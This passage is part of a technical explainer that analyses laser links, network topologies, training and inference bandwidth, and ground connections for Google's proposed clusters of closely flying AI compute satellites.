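This arrangement normally takes one laser per color. *Terabit-scale wavelength-multiplexed transmitter enabled by thin-film lithium tantalate* (2026) describes an alternative in which a microscopic resonator turns the light of one laser into a set of evenly spaced colors. The work is about AI data centers on the ground, but saving parts would matter even more on a satellite with hundreds of transceivers.

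An optical filter merges the colors into one glass fiber, and an amplifier raises their combined power to 5 watts. The light then passes through a telescope, which widens the beam from about a hundredth of a millimeter, the width of the fiber's core, to 10 centimeters. The beam has to be wide because a narrow beam spreads out faster as it travels. There is no air between the satellites to absorb the light or make it flicker.

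On the other satellite, a second telescope gathers the light and focuses it into the core of another fiber. A filter separates the colors and sends each one to its own receiver, which mixes the incoming light with light from a local laser. This technique, called coherent detection, lets the receiver measure the timing of the waves as well as their strength, and electronic circuits turn these measurements back into bits.

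Coherent detection is an unusual choice for a link of a few hundred meters. According to *Bringing coherent closer to compute* (2026), engineers have mostly used it over longer distances because the receivers are complicated and use extra power. Over short distances, they usually vary the brightness of the light instead. Google's researchers chose coherent detection because it fits more data into each color of light, although it needs about 196 photons per bit, compared with about 71 for a beam that switches on and off.

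Flying close together makes ordinary coherent transceivers easier to use in space. When two satellites approach each other at 7 kilometers per second, the Doppler effect raises the frequency of the light by about 4.5 gigahertz, and the receiver has to correct for this. Neighbors in Google's cluster approach each other at no more than about 0.1 meters per second, so the shift is less than 0.1 megahertz, which is too small to matter.

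### How much light arrives

Engineers estimate the light that reaches a receiver with a link budget, which starts with the transmitted power and multiplies it by every gain and loss along the way. For long distances, Google's researchers use this standard formula:

Pr = Pt × Gt × Gr × (λ / 4πd)² × F

Pr is the received power and Pt is the transmitted power. The wavelength is λ, the distance between the satellites is d, and F accounts for other losses. The researchers set it to one half. Gt is the gain of the sending telescope, which is how many times brighter its beam is than a lamp of the same power that shines equally in all directions. Gr measures how well the receiving telescope collects light, on the same scale. A telescope that is 10 centimeters wide and 80 percent efficient has a gain of about 32 billion at this wavelength.

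Over 5,000 kilometers, a typical distance for a long-range link in low Earth orbit, λ / 4πd is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, and its square is about 6.1 × 10⁻²⁸. The product of the two gains is about 1.05 × 10²¹. With a 5-watt transmitter and the factor of one half, the received power is 1.6 microwatts.

A simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. The beam spreads at an angle of about 19 microradians, or millionths of a radian, so after 5,000 kilometers its radius is at least 95 meters. A telescope with a radius of 5 centimeters catches about one part in 3.6 million of the beam, which is 1.4 microwatts out of 5 watts.

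At 71 photons per bit, the 1.6 microwatts that arrive over 5,000 kilometers would be enough for about 175 gigabits per second. That is close to the speed of the long-range lasers now in service, which suggests that the inputs to the calculation are realistic. Google's coherent transceivers need about 10 microwatts for each of 24 colors, or 240 microwatts in total, which is 150 times as much as arrives over that distance.

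Beals put the difference in power at "thousands of times", which is right for a comparison with slower links. A conventional 10-gigabit-per-second link needs about 0.09 microwatts, and 24 coherent channels need about 2,600 times as much.

Because the formula squares the distance, the satellites have to be only about 12 times closer to receive 150 times as much power, which puts the limit for 9.6 terabits per second at about 400 kilometers. Google's researchers give a limit of about 300 kilometers. At that distance the formula gives 0.44 milliwatts, which would be nearly twice the power required.

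Each limit is more than a thousand times the distance between neighboring satellites in Google's cluster, so the amount of light alone cannot explain why they have to fly so close together.

### Why the satellites fly much closer than that

Once all 24 colors work, more light adds little capacity. Doubling the light increases the number of bits each wave carries by at most a quarter, and noise in the electronics soon prevents even that gain. Operators could add colors outside the C-band, but a large increase in capacity requires more beams.

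Over long distances, a second beam from the same telescope would be useless because each beam would be almost 200 meters wide on arrival, and the two would overlap so completely that the receiver could not tell them apart. Parallel beams work only if each one is still narrow when it reaches the other satellite.

The long-distance formula does not apply to such short links. At 1 kilometer, it would give a received power of 40 watts from a 5-watt transmitter, which is impossible. The beam at that distance has not yet spread beyond the edge of the receiving telescope, so the telescope already collects nearly all the light, and moving the satellites closer adds almost none. Physicists call this range the near field.

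In the near field, the designer wants each beam to be as narrow as possible, but a beam that starts too narrow spreads too much on the way. The best compromise is to focus the beam so that its narrowest point lies halfway between the satellites. If the beam has the radius a at both telescopes, the greatest distance L it can cover is:

L = πa² / λ

A beam that starts with a radius of 5 centimeters can cover about 5 kilometers. It shrinks to a radius of 3.5 centimeters at the halfway point and then widens to 5 again. The distance is proportional to the square of the radius, so a beam half as wide can cover a quarter of the distance. A radius of 2.5 centimeters is enough for about 1.25 kilometers, and four such beams fit into a square 10 centimeters wide, in two rows of two. At 0.32 kilometers, a radius of 1.25 centimeters is enough, and the same square holds 16 beams in four rows of four.

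The table applies Google's inputs to a range of distances, with 24 colors of 400 gigabits per second in each beam.

| Distance | What limits the capacity | Beams in a 10 cm square | Capacity each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 km | received light | 1 | about 0.06 Tbps |
| 1,000 km | received light | 1 | about 1.6 Tbps |
| 400 km | received light and number of colors | 1 | 9.6 Tbps |
| 5 km | number of colors | 1 | 9.6 Tbps |
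| 1.25 km | room for beams | 4 | 38.4 Tbps |
| 0.32 km | room for beams | 16 | 153.6 Tbps |

When satellites are more than 400 kilometers apart, halving the distance between them quadruples the link's capacity, because four times as much light arrives. Between 5 and 400 kilometers, moving them closer adds almost no capacity. Below 5 kilometers, halving the distance doubles the capacity, because twice as many beams fit into the same area.

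In a cluster with gaps of a few hundred meters between satellites, link capacity is inversely proportional to distance. The stronger inverse-square law explains why a cluster can have higher-capacity links than a constellation with thousands of kilometers between satellites. Explanations of Google's plan often mention only the inverse-square law. Beals's overview does, and so does *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) when it gives the reason for the cluster's 1-kilometer radius.

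By the same formula, satellites 200 meters apart could exchange 25 beams, each with a radius of about 1 centimeter. The distance between neighbors changes during each orbit, so the designer would have to choose the beam width for the longest distance.

These numbers are a best case because Google's researchers left out beam imperfections, light lost at the edges of the telescopes and aiming errors. A laser beam has no sharp edge, and about 14 percent of its light falls outside the radius that the formula uses. Some of this light would enter the receivers of neighboring beams and act as noise. If designers had to space the beams 50 percent farther apart to prevent this, fewer than half as many would fit.

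Short links also save power. Since nearly all the light arrives, half a milliwatt per beam would be enough for 24 colors even if half of it were lost on the way. The 5-watt amplifier in the long-distance calculation would supply ten thousand times that much, so a satellite could use a much weaker one or perhaps none.

### What Google tested on the bench

In Google's laboratory test, a single pair of transceivers sent 800 gigabits per second in each direction, or 1.6 terabits per second in total, according to Beals. The link budget assumes half that one-way speed for each transceiver. At 800 gigabits per second, 12 transceivers at each end would be enough for a beam of 9.6 terabits per second.

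Google used only one pair of transceivers, so it could not test combining the signals of 12 or 24 pairs, each in a different color, in the same beam. This is a minor gap, because operators of fiber cables combine many colors every day, and the colors behave the same way in empty space. Engineers have less experience with running several beams side by side between two telescopes, and Google has not reported testing this.

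The bench also held both ends of the link still. In orbit, each telescope would have to find another satellite and follow it while its own satellite turned and vibrated. The optics would have to keep their shape in a vacuum, with the Sun on one side and cold space on the other. An orbit in steady sunlight helps, because the temperature changes less than it would if the satellite kept passing through the Earth's shadow.

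### Keeping the beams on target

For a 5-kilometer link, Google's researchers allow the beam to wander by a tenth of the telescope's radius, or 5 millimeters, so the aim must be accurate to about 1 microradian, the angle that a millimeter covers at 1 kilometer. Shorter links need less accurate aim. A beam with a radius of 1.25 centimeters that crosses 0.32 kilometers can be off by about 4 microradians.

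As a neighbor passes directly above or below a satellite, its direction turns by about 1,000 microradians per second relative to the stars. A telescope that kept pointing in a fixed direction would therefore reach an error limit of 1 microradian in about a thousandth of a second.

Even so, tracking a neighbor should be manageable, because its motion is smooth and predictable. A long-range terminal has to turn seven times as fast as one tracking a neighbor when it follows a satellite crossing its view at 7 kilometers per second from 1,000 kilometers away. Google's researchers point out that commercial terminals already aim accurately enough over thousands of kilometers.

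Long-range terminals must also aim ahead of their targets, because the other satellite moves while the light travels. For a target crossing at 7 kilometers per second, the correction is about 47 microradians. Within the cluster, the correction is only about a billionth of a radian, so the terminals can ignore it.

Vibration is harder to predict. A satellite contains spinning wheels that control its orientation, and it may also have cooling pumps and long solar panels that bend slightly whenever it turns. Tilting a body 1 meter wide by 1 microradian moves its edge by only a thousandth of a millimeter. Laser terminals usually correct such small movements with a fast mirror guided by the incoming beam. How well this would work on a satellite full of AI chips depends on a design Google has not yet settled.

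Steering the satellites by tilting them, as McKeen and Manchester did in simulation, would make the lasers harder to aim. If a satellite spread a 20-degree turn over the three minutes between commands from its controller, it would rotate at about 2 milliradians per second, faster than the direction to its neighbor changes. The telescopes would have to compensate for both this rotation and the neighbor's swing of about 19 degrees, so they might have to turn almost 40 degrees to either side.

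*A 200 gigabit laser link beamed from a tissue box sized satellite* (Rojas, 2026) describes how NASA's TBIRD experiment aimed its fast laser at the ground by turning the whole satellite instead of using a moving mount. This saves weight and parts, but works for only one target at a time. A satellite in a cluster has to stay connected to several neighbors in different directions, so each of its telescopes needs its own way of turning.

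Before two satellites can track each other, their beams have to meet. If a satellite knows its neighbor's position to within 1 meter, as McKeen and Manchester assume, it has to search a circle 1 meter in radius with a beam about 1 centimeter in radius. The circle has about ten thousand times the area of the beam, and any error in the satellite's own orientation enlarges the search area. The terminal could widen its beam for the search, scan the area in a pattern, or use a camera to look for a bright lamp on its neighbor. Search time matters more here than on an internet satellite, because chips that share a model may have to wait for a lost link to return.

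All the beams between two satellites point in the same direction, so one mount can aim the whole bundle. If the bundle twists too far, the outer beams will miss their receivers. With 16 beams in a 10-centimeter square, a twist of a little over 1 degree would move the corner beams by a tenth of a beam's radius, and it is easy to keep the twist below that.

A large system would still have many beams to steer. Van Berkel counts 32,000 to 48,000 for a 1-gigawatt system of 8,000 satellites, each linked to four or six others. Van Berkel expects links between opposite edges of the formation to be especially difficult. Such a link would be about 18 kilometers long in a flat grid of 89 by 90 satellites spaced 200 meters apart. One beam could still carry 9.6 terabits per second over that distance, but several beams could no longer share a 10-centimeter telescope.

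### What the links would cost each satellite

Each beam of 9.6 terabits per second needs 24 coherent transceivers at each end, each carrying 400 gigabits per second. On the ground, a transceiver of this kind typically uses around 15 watts. At that rate, one beam to each of four neighbors would take about 1.4 kilowatts per satellite, or 5 percent of the 28 kilowatts that Google's researchers estimate for a Starlink v2 mini.

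More beams would soon use too much of the satellite's power. Four beams to each neighbor, enough for the tens of terabits per second that Beals mentioned, would take about 5.8 kilowatts, a fifth of the total. With 16 beams to each neighbor, the satellite would need 1,536 transceivers and about 23 kilowatts, which would leave little for the chips. Power, rather than room, would therefore limit the number of beams on a small satellite. Satellites with 100 kilowatts or more could power several beams, and newer transceivers may need less power per bit.

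The simplified receiver in *Bringing coherent closer to compute* could eventually help. It receives its reference light along with the data instead of producing it with its own laser. So far, this design has worked over a few millimeters on a chip.

The telescopes and their mounts add weight. Google has not published a design from which to estimate how much, but some existing satellites already carry several terminals each.

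### The fastest lasers in orbit

SpaceX's Starlink is the largest laser network in orbit. Its website lists three lasers on each satellite, with speeds of up to 200 gigabits per second. Google's researchers and van Berkel both use an older figure of about 100 gigabits per second, which the researchers give for distances of up to 5,400 kilometers. A single beam in Google's design would carry 48 times the newer figure, but over a much shorter distance.

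Each satellite in SpaceX's next generation, Starlink V3, has six 400-gigabit-per-second lasers, for a total of 2.4 terabits per second, according to Converge Digest. One of these lasers would carry as much data as one of the 24 colors in Google's beam. The first V3 satellites reached orbit on September 28, 2026 (Wall, 2026, *Wow! Watch SpaceX's Starship megarocket deploy satellites into orbit for 1st time*). CircleID's *SpaceX Deploys First 26 Starlink V3 Satellites on Starship* cautions that the promised capacity depends on the satellites passing their checks and entering service.

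Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Revolutionizing Wireless Communications with Space Data Centers* that links between satellites already reach 400 gigabits per second, but they wrote this a few months before the first V3 launch and do not describe a measurement in orbit. For satellites in regular service, the operator's figure of 200 gigabits per second is safer.

TBIRD reached the same 200 gigabits per second from orbit to the ground, a result that MIT's technology roadmap *Satellite Lasercom* calls groundbreaking. SatNews' *SpaceX Unveils 250 kW Starlink Gen3 AI Satellites Featuring 10 Tbps Throughput* (2026) describes satellites that SpaceX has announced with a throughput of 10 terabits per second, about what Google wants for one link. But that figure may be the sum of many connections, so a single laser would not necessarily carry that much.

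On the ground, Chinese researchers have sent 1 terabit per second by laser through open air. *China posts highest data rate in ground-based laser communication test* (Jiang, 2026) reports that transmission efficiency stayed above 95 percent in strong turbulence. The link also ran without errors for periods on the order of hours, according to *面向6G 我国完成国内激光通信最高速率无线实验验证* (高, 2026). Turbulence made the test harder than Google's task, since satellites in a cluster would not have to deal with it, but having both terminals on the ground made it easier. The Chinese team now plans to put a terminal on a satellite, where it will have to keep its aim while moving.

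## What the network can carry between satellites and to the ground

A cluster needs more than fast links between neighbors to work as one computer. Each satellite can carry only a few lasers, so data for a distant satellite has to pass through the satellites in between. When all the satellites exchange data at once, traffic concentrates on the links in the middle of the cluster, which limit how large a job the cluster can do. The results then travel to users on the ground over connections much slower than the lasers between satellites.

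### How engineers divide a job among chips

Engineers combine several ways of dividing a model among chips, and each produces a different kind of traffic. Tensor parallelism splits each layer across chips, which must constantly exchange small amounts of data to add up their partial results. *AsterMind V1* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of these sums for eight chips. Adding up 4 kilobytes per chip took 15 microseconds with all eight chips on one satellite and 47 microseconds with the chips on eight satellites in a ring, 1 kilometer apart. For a model with 94 layers and two sums per layer, the sums would take about 9 milliseconds per token across eight satellites, compared with 3 on one, which is a good reason to keep this traffic on one satellite.

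In pipeline parallelism, one group of chips holds the first layers of the model, the next group holds the following layers, and so on. Each group passes its results only to the next, so neighboring satellites can handle this traffic well.

In data parallelism, copies of the model combine their corrections after every step. This exchange, called an all-reduce, needs the whole network. Van Berkel considers a model with a trillion parameters (adjustable numbers) training on 8,000 racks of chips. In that case, only the data-parallel traffic has to cross the middle of the network, because the other exchanges stay within a rack or a small group of racks.

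### Grids and switched networks

The simplest network for a cluster is a mesh, in which each satellite has links to its nearest neighbors. Linking the two ends of every row and column to form rings turns the mesh into a torus. Google already wires groups of TPUs in its ground data centers as tori, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe a second network there that connects the groups. They have not published a layout for the satellites, but they require each satellite to have a stable set of neighbors, which suggests a mesh.

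Large data centers on Earth usually connect their racks through a Clos network, made of several layers of switches. Each rack links to switches in the layer above, and those link to a top layer, so there are many equally short routes between any two racks. This takes many cables, which are cheap in a building.

Engineers compare networks by their bisection bandwidth, the data rate that the network can carry between its two halves. To find it for a square mesh, one cuts the square down the middle and counts the links that the cut crosses, one per row. In a torus, every row is a ring, so the cut crosses each row twice. If N is the number of racks or satellites, B the speed of one link and W the number of links from each rack, the formulas are:

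Flat torus: 2 × N^(1/2) × B

Cubic torus: 2 × N^(2/3) × B

Clos network: ½ × N × W × B

Bisection bandwidth doubles with the number of racks in a Clos network, but doubling the number of satellites raises it by only 41 percent in a flat torus and 59 percent in a cubic one. Each satellite's share therefore shrinks as the cluster grows.

### A gigawatt of satellites

Van Berkel applied these formulas in July 2026 to a data center of about 1 gigawatt. A modern rack uses about 120 kilowatts, and van Berkel estimates that a Starlink V3 satellite produces about 100. Van Berkel therefore treated one satellite as one rack and compared 8,000 racks on the ground with 8,000 satellites, arranged either in a flat formation of 89 by 90 or in a cube with 20 satellites along each edge.

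The square root of 8,000 is about 89, and its two-thirds power is 400. A cut through the middle would therefore cross about 89 links in a flat mesh and 400 in a cubic one. Van Berkel's text gives these numbers for the tori, but the calculation doubles them, which is correct because tori have wraparound links. On the ground, the 4,000 racks in one half can each send on 72 links, which makes 288,000 links. Each carries 800 gigabits per second, compared with 100 for the Starlink lasers in the example. The ground network can therefore move about 12,900 times as much data between its halves as the flat torus, and about 2,900 times as much as the cubic one.

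How much this slows training depends on how many operations the chips perform for each byte they exchange. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, and van Berkel assumes that 12 bytes per parameter cross the middle of the network after each step. The number of operations per byte is therefore about half the number of tokens in a batch, the set of examples that all the copies together process in one step.

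With a batch of one million tokens, the chips do 500,000 operations per byte. A ground data center that sustains 2 × 10²¹ operations per second has to move 4,000 terabytes per second between its halves, less than the 28,800 its switches can handle. The flat torus can move 2.2 terabytes per second and the cube 10, so they would train the model about 1,800 and 400 times more slowly, respectively. Van Berkel concludes that training leading models competitively in orbit is not credible within two to three years, and that even ten years looks optimistic.

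That result depends heavily on link speed and batch size. Van Berkel also considers links of 10 terabits per second, the speed Google wants, but keeps the batch at one million tokens. That batch is very small for such a large machine. Each rack would process only 125 tokens in each 3-millisecond step. Meta used batches of up to 16 million tokens to train its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. The table applies van Berkel's formulas to both batch sizes.

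| Network of 8,000 | Speed of each link | Data rate between halves | Training speed relative to the ground, 1 million tokens | Same, 16 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clos network on the ground | 800 Gbps | 28,800 TB/s | 100% | 100% |
| Flat torus | 100 Gbps | 2.2 TB/s | 0.06% | 0.9% |
| Cubic torus | 100 Gbps | 10 TB/s | 0.25% | 4% |
| Flat torus | 10 Tbps | 224 TB/s | 6% | 89% |
| Cubic torus | 10 Tbps | 1,000 TB/s | 25% | 100% |

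Today's Starlink lasers have far too little bandwidth to train a leading model this way at either batch size. With Google's planned links and a large batch, bandwidth would almost stop being the obstacle. Beyond some batch size, extra examples add little to each training step, but 16 million tokens is a tested size.

The percentages are still approximate. As van Berkel points out, the usual all-reduce methods for a torus send the data across the middle more than once, which would lower the percentages. But the corrections take up only about two of the 12 bytes per parameter, so a carefully written program might send less.

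Delay is a separate problem. Van Berkel assumes 20 microseconds for each hop between satellites, so a message takes about 1.8 milliseconds to cross the flat formation and 0.6 milliseconds to cross the cube, compared with 4 microseconds on the ground. A delay of 1.8 milliseconds would severely slow a 3-millisecond training step but matter much less in the 48-millisecond step needed for a larger batch. Light covers 200 meters in less than a microsecond, so almost all of the assumed delay would come from the satellites' equipment, and better switches could reduce it.

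Van Berkel finds that using fewer, larger satellites would reduce how much data the network can carry. If each satellite had eight times the computing power, 1,000 of them could replace the 8,000, but a cut through the cube would cross only a quarter as many links. This assumes that a larger satellite has no more laser beams than a small one. With eight times the power, it could probably run eight times as many beams to each neighbor, and the cut would then cross twice as many beams as it does with 8,000 satellites.

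At the size of Google's example, the network is much less of a problem. A line across the 81-satellite grid crosses about nine links between nearest neighbors. At 9.6 terabits per second each, these links could carry about 11 terabytes per second in total. With 28 kilowatts per satellite and the same efficiency as the ground data center, the cluster would need roughly 9 terabytes per second, even with the small batch. But the cluster would have only 2.3 megawatts of power. Van Berkel estimates that training leading models takes tens of megawatts and that demand grows 2.2-fold each year, so Google would need either much larger clusters or a way to train one model on many of them.

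### When a model does not fit on one satellite

Van Berkel is more hopeful about inference, because a trillion-parameter model needs only a handful of racks even when several copies share the load, and proposes fitting each model on one satellite, with no traffic between satellites. Inside a rack, the time taken to read the model from memory usually limits inference speed, and a rack in orbit has the same memory as one on the ground. This is a good argument for inference on self-contained satellites like SpaceX's AI1, but not for linking satellites into a cluster as Google plans.

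*Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (Troch, Sanchez-Vital and colleagues, 2026) studies the effects of splitting inference among satellites. Data centers on the ground often split inference among machines because its two stages suit different hardware. In prefill, the model processes the whole question at once. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. The model stores its intermediate results from the question in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the question again for every new token.

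If one satellite reads the question and another writes the answer, the first has to send the cache to the second once per question. For a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, the cache is 3.15 gigabytes for a question of 8,000 tokens and 12.62 gigabytes for one of 32,000. At 100 gigabits per second, sending it takes up 24 to 31 percent of the user's wait for the first token. At 800 gigabits per second, the speed Google reached in its bench test, the share falls to between 3.8 and 5.8 percent, about the same as on the ground. This form of inference therefore needs fast links, but the satellites do not have to fly in a tight cluster, because 1,000 kilometers of distance adds only 3.3 milliseconds.

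The result is very different when operators split the model's layers themselves. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Some ground data centers put the experts on separate machines so that many users can share them. Each token then has to travel to the experts and back in every layer, which makes 188 trips in a model with 94 layers. Troch and colleagues calculate that if each trip is 100 kilometers, the trips take 63 milliseconds in total, which would limit each user to about 16 tokens per second.

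The calculation allows trips between satellites to take up a tenth of the time per token. At 100 tokens per second for each user, that is 1 millisecond, in which light travels 300 kilometers, or 1.6 kilometers per trip. With links of 800 gigabits per second, the satellites could be about 1 to 3 kilometers apart for the three models in the study. At 1,000 tokens per second, they could be no more than a few hundred meters apart, however fast the links were. The real limits would be tighter because the calculation leaves out congestion and the time that equipment needs to process each message. But it also assumes that the chips cannot do other work while messages travel, which makes it stricter than necessary.

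Among uses other than training, this one best justifies a tight cluster. It needs much less capacity than Google plans: at the lower of the two speeds, 100 to 400 gigabits per second would be enough for satellites 100 to 300 meters apart. Troch and colleagues suggest that radio might be enough at such distances. A ground test sent 221 gigabits per second by radio over 500 meters, and radio beams are easier to aim than laser beams because they are wider.

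It is unclear how often operators would need the arrangement. They can avoid it whenever the whole model fits on one satellite, which is easier on SpaceX's 120-kilowatt AI1 than on a small satellite carrying a few dozen TPUs.

### Satellites that work only as switches

The satellites could also use a switched network like those in data centers on the ground. Pénot and Balakrishnan propose reserving some satellites as switches, with many laser links and few or no AI chips, while the others compute. Each computing satellite links to two switches, and each of those switches links to every switch in a top layer, so data can travel between any two computing satellites without passing through a third that is busy with its own computation.

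The links of such a network run across the whole cluster, so other satellites can block them. Pénot and Balakrishnan simulated a full orbit to find which pairs of satellites always have a clear view of each other. They then had a computer search for a way to assign every satellite a place in the network so that no link is ever blocked. For networks with three or more layers, the search succeeded in every case they tried, with cluster radii from 500 meters to 2 kilometers and 4 to 12 links per switch. They tested only their own cluster designs, the tilted sheet and the three-dimensional cluster, so it is not known whether Google's grid would work as well.

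The price is the computing power that the switching satellites do not provide. If each switch has k links and the network has L layers, counting the computing satellites as one of them, the share of satellites left for computing in a full network with at least three layers is:

k / (k + 4L − 6)

With 16 links per switch and three layers, 16/22 of the satellites, or 73 percent, are computing satellites. A full network of this kind has 88 satellites, of which 64 compute and 24 are switches. A version cut down to the 81 satellites in Google's example would have about 58 computing satellites and 23 switches.

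In return, the two halves of the cluster could exchange data at the combined rate of about 58 links, compared with nine in a plain mesh. The operator would give up more than a quarter of the cluster's computing power for about six times the bandwidth. That would be a bad trade for inference on single satellites, and probably for training with large batches on a cluster this small, since the mesh already has enough capacity. It would suit work in which every satellite must exchange data with every other, such as sending tokens to experts across the cluster.

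A switch with 16 links would need 16 separately aimed telescopes. A satellite without AI chips could easily power a full beam on each link, which would take about 5.8 kilowatts in all. Pénot and Balakrishnan have not solved the placement problem for 16 links.

A larger cluster of 7,680 satellites would need five layers if each switch had 16 links, and only 53 percent of the satellites would compute. Keeping it to three layers would take more than 170 links per switch. Van Berkel suggests a similar network with two parallel formations, one for the 8,000 computing satellites and one for the switches, but does not calculate how many switches it would need.

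The Sun's direction may also limit when some links can be used. One standard for laser terminals excludes pointing within 30 degrees of the Sun because sunlight can disturb the receiver, according to *Deep Tech to Space* (Weiss, Sagmeister and colleagues, 2026), a study done to support the European Space Agency. In Google's flat grid, all the links lie in the orbital plane and stay at least 59 degrees from the Sun. In the weeks when the tilted sheet turns edge-on to the Sun, some of its links would at times point almost straight at the Sun. Operators would have to send data by other routes until the sheet had turned further.

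### Training with fewer exchanges

Van Berkel sees no obvious alternative to the all-reduce, but the chips do not have to perform one after every training step. Google researchers have developed a method called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) that requires it much less often. Several groups of chips, called learners, each train their own copy of the model independently for a fixed number of steps. The learners then average the changes to their copies and use the result to update a shared model, from which they all continue training.

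If the satellites exchange updates every 100 training steps instead of after every step, they send a hundredth of the data. They can reduce it further by rounding the numbers they send. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated training over long-distance fiber and found that five bits per number were enough. A model with 100 billion parameters would then send 62.5 gigabytes every 100 steps instead of 200 gigabytes after every step, which cuts the total by a factor of 320. A 100-gigabit-per-second Starlink laser could send 62.5 gigabytes in five seconds.

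The evidence for five bits is thin, because Reddy measured it on a network with only 22,000 parameters. A language model with 70 million parameters did well with a single bit, but only in the early part of training. Reddy concludes that between one and five bits are needed. The small network also tolerated missing 2 percent of the exchanges, which would be useful in orbit when a laser loses its target. Errors in the scales, each shared by a block of 32 numbers, were far more harmful. The language model's training collapsed when about one in a million of the bits encoding these scales was wrong, so links would have to detect damaged data and discard it.

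Other results from 2025 and 2026 are encouraging. According to *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), with up to eight copies of a model training in parallel, DiLoCo has produced models that predict text as well as those trained the standard way, and it tolerates delays of several seconds per exchange between copies. Researchers have paid less attention to how well the finished models do on practical tasks.

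*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes a version of DiLoCo in which the chips wait less for one another. In a simulation with eight learners and links of 200 megabits per second, training on a trillion tokens took about 16 weeks, compared with 29 for ordinary DiLoCo. These links are 1/500 as fast as the Starlink laser in van Berkel's calculation.

Google's latest version also lets learners work at different speeds. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google DeepMind team has each learner send its changes to a central program, which combines the changes it has received once enough learners have sent theirs, so a learner that fails or falls behind does not stop the others. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each fail about once a year, a system with 16 learners spent 86 percent of its chip time on useful work, compared with 40 percent for one large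 group that could shrink when chips failed and grow again afterward. The real training runs used thousands of chips, and the models did about as well as those from standard training.

By van Berkel's formula, exchanging five bits per parameter once every 100 steps would reduce traffic about 1,900-fold, just enough to train on the flat torus with 100-gigabit links and the small batch. However, each of the 8,000 satellites would have to be a separate learner, and the results above come from 8 or 16 learners. With 16 learners, each would consist of 500 satellites that would still have to combine their corrections after every step.

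For now, DiLoCo would help Google most with the links between clusters. Each cluster could be one learner, with fast lasers connecting its satellites and ordinary long-range lasers connecting it to other clusters. That would let Google train a model too large for 2.3 megawatts without building a formation of thousands of satellites. If later versions of DiLoCo work with thousands of learners, and each learner fits on one satellite, Google would have little reason to fly the satellites close together for training.

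### Reaching the ground

Google plans to use radio for its pilot project and lasers later. Radio passes through clouds and needs less precise aim than lasers, but it carries less data. Weiss and colleagues write that a satellite in a sun-synchronous orbit typically sends tens to hundreds of megabits per second to the ground, though the best Earth-observation satellites peak at several gigabits per second.

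A laser can transmit data much faster in clear weather. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues name NASA's TBIRD as the leader, with 200 gigabits per second in 2023. The Chinese ground test, at a terabit per second, suggests that turbulence does not rule out higher speeds.

Links from the ground up to satellites are often slower still. *Toward Communication-Efficient Space Data Centers* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists 5 to 20 megabits per second for uploads from an ordinary Starlink terminal, and up to 10 gigabits per second for a commercial service from the satellite operator SES. An optical link by Airbus and the French space agency also reaches 10 gigabits per second, and NASA's designs for laser relays reach 100 or more. By comparison, a single section of a modern data center network handles about 200 terabits per second.

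A satellite in low orbit is also out of a ground station's view most of the time. According to Guo and colleagues, a satellite that passes directly overhead at 550 kilometers is in view for about 4.5 minutes. At TBIRD's speed, it could send at most 6.75 terabytes in that time, and a cloud could prevent the transfer. An operator would need stations in several places with different weather, but Weiss and colleagues note that optical stations are still rare and expensive. Google's cluster would pass near both poles on every orbit, so a polar station could contact it often. However, polar stations cost more to build and run, and may have poor connections to the rest of the world.

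The data could instead travel through other satellites. Wang and colleagues propose a combined system in which a few gateway satellites in each cluster connect by laser to a communications constellation, which reaches users by radio. The cluster would always have a connection, and clouds would interfere much less. Unlike SpaceX, Google would presumably have to pay another operator for the capacity.

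Wang and colleagues simulated such a service with 20 clusters of 16 satellites in dawn-dusk orbit and 640 communications satellites, each able to send 10 gigabits per second to the ground. In the simulation, the clusters ran a 70-billion-parameter model for five million people at once, and most of them received answers fast enough for a conversation. When only the communications satellites did the computing, about 32 percent of people received answers that fast. The result is stronger evidence for the route to the ground than for the tight cluster, because a model of that size fits on one rack-sized satellite and the simulation includes no delay between the satellites of a cluster.

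### Chatbot answers and training data

Text takes very little capacity. If a million people each receive 50 tokens per second, at about four bytes per token, the total is 1.6 gigabits per second. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) puts the typical rate at about 20 gigabits per second for every 2 megawatts of inference, allowing for compressed images, sound and video. One TBIRD-class laser could handle that rate for a cluster of 81 small satellites. The paper's upper limit is 50 to 100 times higher per megawatt, at 10 to 20 terabits per second for 20 megawatts, so a service that handles mostly video could overwhelm the ground links.

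Training data is a bigger load, but how much bigger depends on the kind. A training set of 15 trillion tokens takes up about 60 terabytes as text. At 100 gigabits per second, sending it up would take 80 minutes of contact, or about 18 overhead passes. Singh's objection that the training data is on the ground is therefore weak for text if fast optical uplinks become available. Ten petabytes of video would take more than nine days of unbroken contact at the same speed, or about 3,000 passes. The finished trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, would come down in under three minutes at that speed. An operator could finish sooner by using several stations at once or a relay. At 10 gigabits per second, every transfer would take ten times as long.

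Sun and colleagues found a less encouraging result for work that uses a lot of raw data. They simulated 30 ground stations sending images through 24 relay satellites to one data center in orbit. Each link to the ground would have to carry more than 100 gigabits per second to keep a data center of more than 50 megawatts busy. They propose sending a summary of each image that contains only the features the task requires. This reduced the traffic by more than 98 percent, and the system still completed its task correctly 94 percent of the time.

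The images came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of images that are each 32 pixels wide. Summaries are suitable for learning to sort images into ten categories, but a language model has to learn from the full text. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that choosing what to leave out is much harder for language models. Their 50-megawatt limit also depends on how much computing each image needs. Language models do far more computing per byte of input, so the same links could supply enough text for a much larger data center.

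Operators also have to send new software and models to the satellites. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Infrastructure in Space*, describe a system on the Chinese satellite BUPT-2 that sends only the parts of a program that have changed, which cut the time to transmit updates by 57 percent on average. They also warn that ordinary training and inference software is designed for a network that never drops out, which satellites with brief contact times cannot provide. This problem affects links to ground stations and widely spread constellations more than Google's cluster, where neighboring satellites stay in view of one another.

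### The wait for users far from the orbit

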